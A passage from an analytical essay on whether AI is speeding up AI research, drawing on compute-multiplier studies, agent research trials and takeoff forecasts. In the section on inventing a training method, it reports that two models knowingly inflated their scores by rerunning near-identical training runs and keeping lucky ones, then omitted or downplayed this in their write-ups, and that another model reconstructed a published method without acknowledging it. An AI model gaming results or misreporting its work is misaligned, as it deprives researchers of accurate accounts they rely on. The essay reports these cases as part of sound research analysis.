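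GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03, so models have improved about 85-fold since then. In Levin search, each bit of guidance halves the computation. By that measure, models have gained about 6.4 bits, and the best one is 1.2 bits ahead of the experts. Most of the gain came while models were still worse than people at choosing experiments, so it was of little use to a laboratory with good researchers.

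The multiplier has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. It has doubled with every 4.6-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is about 16% per point. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each point made research at least 15% more productive. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because choosing experiments is only part of research. If experiments make up half of research effort, making them 16% more efficient raises overall research productivity by about 8%, and the rest of the 15% would have to come from faster coding and analysis. The 16% figure is also uncertain and could be anywhere from 8% to 25%.

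Another experiment by Jaffe and Sherburn bears on how well thinking can replace computing. They made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran, until it had produced 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. The model began to predict results and to list conditions for stopping a run early. It was 1.38 times as efficient with processor time, at 53% higher total cost. The interval for that multiplier, 0.86 to 2.18, includes 1, so the extra thinking may not have helped. Still, the multiplier rose with the amount of thinking across all four settings they tried.

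Opus 5.0 did worse without a clean score to work toward. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method and the validation data, so the model had to build its own measure of progress, and its multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The experts never attempted this harder version, so 0.54 probably understates how the model would compare with them. The drop isn't statistically significant with so few tasks, but it is what we would expect if good guidance depends partly on a good check.

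Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 official submissions and about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs, and none contained a component that wasn't already in the literature. The human experts didn't invent anything either, so 40 hours on one processor may simply favour recombining known methods.

Prime Intellect, an AI company, found much the same in a contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The baseline takes 3,290 steps and the human record is 2,600. In about nine days, Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726, which is 82% of the way from the baseline to the human record. No model in the contest produced a fundamentally new method.

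### Inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI, a research group, directly tested whether models could invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The human technique has a model teach itself from its previous mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had never seen the technique, each got 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access.

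On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But its technique also slowed training, and at equal training time it achieved 15%. Even that seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance at all.

Both models then made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the lucky ones. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and barely mentioned them in its write-up, while Sol left them out of its own. Checking a small improvement properly takes many runs, even when the score itself is easy to compute. If the true gain is half the standard deviation between runs, it takes about 32 runs of each version for that gain to equal two standard errors.

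Newer models probably had the published paper in their training data. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly reconstructing the method, without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up after several bad results. Owen and Bye gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, and it still fell short of the original score. These models had the idea, so they must have been missing something other than guidance about which idea to try. However, the test covers only one method, which people selected from a much larger pool of attempts because it worked.

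### Research without a score

Many research questions have no numerical score to optimise. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 on the central questions of two unpublished papers. For each question, the agent had six days, web access, processor time and $3,000 for running the model. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as they would a submission to a leading conference.

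The agents did all the engineering without help, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents proposed directions close to the human authors' own, then discarded them after tests on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, never fundamentally changed course, and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software produced nearly all the same failures.

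Poor checking explains only some of this. The agents sent drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times. The reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the objections the human authors made later. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the study. The reviewers correctly rejected the work, but the agents had no good guide to what to try next.

The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, and two papers are a very small sample. Kirgis and colleagues also used an older model than the one that beat the experts on *TasteVal*, so some of the contrast may come from the model rather than the task. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models, including the more recent Fable 5, which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the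 time. Random guessing would match their preference 50% of the time, and Baig and colleagues estimate that people agree with each other 77% of the time.

These experiments fit the account of guided search. When results can be checked quickly and reliably, models trained on human research propose good enough candidates that a few dozen hours of experiments can beat an expert, but the models do much worse when the check is noisy or missing. Laboratories now divide the work roughly along these lines. The *Technical primer* that Britain's AI Security Institute published on 30 November 2026 notes that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue. The experiments don't show how much of AI research has a quick check, or how much of it developers could reorganise so that it does.

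### Naam's case for diminishing returns

Ramez Naam, whose 2014 essays included the square law and relied on an analogy, used data in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026). In that September 2026 piece, he argued that AI already helps to improve itself, but that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If the loop sustains itself at a $g$ of 1, this puts $g$ between 0.1 and 0.2. Each doubling of cumulative research effort would then take 74% to 87% longer than the last, compared with about 35% longer if $g$ is 0.56, the estimate derived from Cunningham and colleagues' figures.

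Naam draws on the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, and data from OpenAI. He argues that impressive increases in AI's scores bring sharply diminishing returns in real research. He also argues that keeping up the pace of progress takes exponentially more resources, and that better AI may be necessary just to maintain the current rate. He saw no sign of runaway acceleration, but says he could well be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. He still expects it to progress faster than nearly any other technology.

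Exponentially rising costs are compatible with any value of $g$, so only Naam's estimate of the loop's strength counts against an explosion. He published it five weeks before METR's assessment of Anthropic's internal models. If AI did cause most of a doubling in one year, a $g$ of 0.1 or 0.2 looks too low, at least for Anthropic.

Whether a trend shows acceleration can also depend on which quantity is plotted. In Jaffe and Sherburn's data, the compute multiplier grows much faster after December 2025. But the models' final scores, not adjusted for how much computing each model used, double every 14.6 months with no significant break.

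Both can be true of the same runs. Suppose that on some task each doubling of processor time adds 0.1 to the score, and the expert ends at 1. A model that ends at 1.1 would have matched the expert in half the time, so its multiplier is 2, and one that ends at 1.2 has a multiplier of 4. If final scores double at regular intervals, the rise from 0.25 to 0.5 doubles the multiplier two and a half times, and the rise from 0.5 to 1, which takes just as long, doubles it five times. The multiplier, which measures the computing saved, therefore doubles faster and faster even though the scores double at a steady rate.

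An estimate of takeoff speed does not depend on the choice of capability scale if it covers the whole feedback loop. In Cunningham and colleagues' calculation, capability enters twice: as the points that a doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds, and as the extra research that each point makes possible. Rescaling the points changes these two quantities in opposite ways, so $g$ stays the same. The quantity to measure is how much more research gets done when algorithms become twice as efficient. METR researchers call the link from capability to the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain relationship in that model, so the remaining problem is a lack of data.

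### What one fast year leaves open

Even an exact measurement of the past year's speed-up wouldn't be enough to predict what happens next. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that research effort has tripled every year. If it would triple every year without AI's help, then under Jones's equation, in which ideas get harder to find, software improves at a steady exponential rate before AI contributes anything.

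Suppose AI then multiplies research effort by four, and that multiple never grows. Software progress averages twice its old rate over the first year, but it slows as the easier ideas are used up. By the end of that year the pace is only a third above the old rate, and over the second year it averages about 1.2 times the old rate. These ratios are the same however quickly ideas get harder to find, as long as progress was steady beforehand.

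As Cotra points out, researchers need an ever larger boost from AI just to maintain the doubled pace. AI must multiply research effort by 2 at the start, by 6 after one year and by 18 after two. For the pace to rise further, the multiplier has to grow even faster.

A fading speed-up and a steady one give the same average for the first year. They differ within the year, but new models arrive months apart, and METR's confidence interval is too wide to distinguish them. Waiting for more data may help less than hoped, because *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also finds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Cotra warns that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, but explicitly only if the acceleration compounds, and one year of data doesn't show whether it does.

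### What the AI Futures Project measured and assumed

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, publishes the best-known forecasts of a fast takeoff. Its model includes a milestone called the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

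The group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, from November 2026, reports that all its authors now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the author who expected it soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They now see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research.

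Such a forecast is based partly on measurements of benchmark scores, the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, and the growth in computing power. Forecasters must judge how much of the recent acceleration to attribute to AI. They also have to assume what level of coding ability would be enough to replace the engineers, and how quickly research judgement improves as general capability rises.

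The model's results depend heavily on the last assumption. Jaffe and Sherburn replaced the model's figure for it with their own measurement, which comes from only eight small tasks with clean scores, and assumed that judgement improves as fast in large-scale research as it does on those tasks. This raised the probability that better judgement alone would be enough for runaway progress from 51% to 88%, and moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast.

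None of these inputs is a theorem about learning or search. Cotra, Naam, Cunningham and colleagues, and Davidson and Houlden don't use one either; they combine growth equations with fitted or estimated numbers. No parameter in these models depended on the exponential-time hypothesis, which AI systems refuted in October 2026. A lower bound would fit most naturally as a limit on how efficient AI software can become, but Davidson and Houlden based that limit on a comparison with the human brain.
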